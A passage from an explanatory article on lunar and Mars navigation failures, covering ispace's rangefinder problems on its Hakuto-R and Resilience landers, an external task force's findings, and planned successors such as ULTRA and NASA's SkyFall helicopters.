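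Such tests cover only the events that engineers think to simulate. Checking the software's output during flight could catch some of the others. Hakuto-R's software calculated an altitude of zero, but the lander kept descending without touching the ground. Software that checked for this contradiction could have started using the rangefinder again, although the lander might no longer have had enough fuel to land.

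### The rangefinder on Mission 2

In *A Japanese lander crashed on the Moon after losing track*, ispace's chief technology officer said the company had improved the software and the approach to the landing site for its second mission. The new target was in Mare Frigoris, which LROC's *HAKUTO-R Venture Moon Mission 2 Landing Site* describes as a volcanic region with large wrinkle ridges.

The second lander, Resilience, crashed on 6 June 2025. ispace (2025) found that the rangefinder began giving valid readings too late for the lander to slow down, and ruled out the landing software as the cause. According to Mehta in *Moon Monday #228*, the readings became correct only about a kilometre above the surface. The rangefinder was a different model from Mission 1's because the supplier had discontinued that one. The crash therefore provides little evidence about whether the improved software would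 have coped with a crater rim.

It does show that engineers should revisit the analysis when a sensor is replaced, just as when the terrain changes. ispace's *External Review Task Force Report* (2026), by eight outside members and four from the company, found that ispace had tested and modelled the rangefinder as a "black box", defined only by its performance specifications. Mynavi News adds that nobody had tested it at the actual descent speed.

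The software could handle the failure of one rangefinder but had no procedure for poor performance by both. Engineers had identified this risk and told ispace's management, but management misjudged it, mainly by underestimating its probability. A spare rangefinder of the same type offers little protection against a shared weakness, as in the earlier fault tree with two sensors and spray.

The task force also found that the lander had about 4 per cent more propellant than the descent plan allowed it to use. It recommended using such a surplus for a safer approach. A safer approach might have given Resilience more time to slow down, but more propellant alone would not have corrected Hakuto-R's altitude.

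The task force's main technical recommendation was terrain-relative navigation, in which a camera recognises features on the ground. It specified that this system must not depend on an existing altitude estimate, because an error in that estimate could spread to the system meant to correct it. Ingenuity's last flights showed that camera-based navigation can also fail, so engineers would have to test the new system over smooth ground and in poor light.

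### Successors planned for 2028

ispace plans to use terrain-relative navigation based on technology from SLIM, a Japanese government lander. Its next lander, ULTRA, passed its preliminary design review in November 2026 and should launch in 2028, according to sorae's *ispace、月着陸船「ULTRA」の基本設計審査を完了 エンジン変更を反映し次の開発段階へ* (2026). Until it flies, nobody can say whether the changes work on the Moon.

NASA plans to launch three helicopters slightly larger than Ingenuity in 2028, on a mission called SkyFall. The project scientist says in *NASA's SkyFall helicopters will 'show us parts of Mars'* that they are being designed to operate "in exactly the same way" as Ingenuity. This makes the team's experience useful, but it would be a concern if the new helicopters also depended on textured ground. Ingenuity's investigators recommended navigation that can handle terrain with few features.

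*Structure-Invariant Range-Visual-Inertial Odometry* (2024) describes a navigation method for another proposed Mars helicopter, designed to fly over cliffs, craters and steep slopes. The method does not assume flat ground, but the camera can still run out of points to track.

SkyFall's landing sites are not yet final, and NASA plans two workshops in 2027 to help choose them. The project's reference site has buried ice and terrain shaped by glaciers or frost. Each helicopter could travel 200 to 300 km, so the team would need to check the ground along the planned routes as well as at the landing sites.
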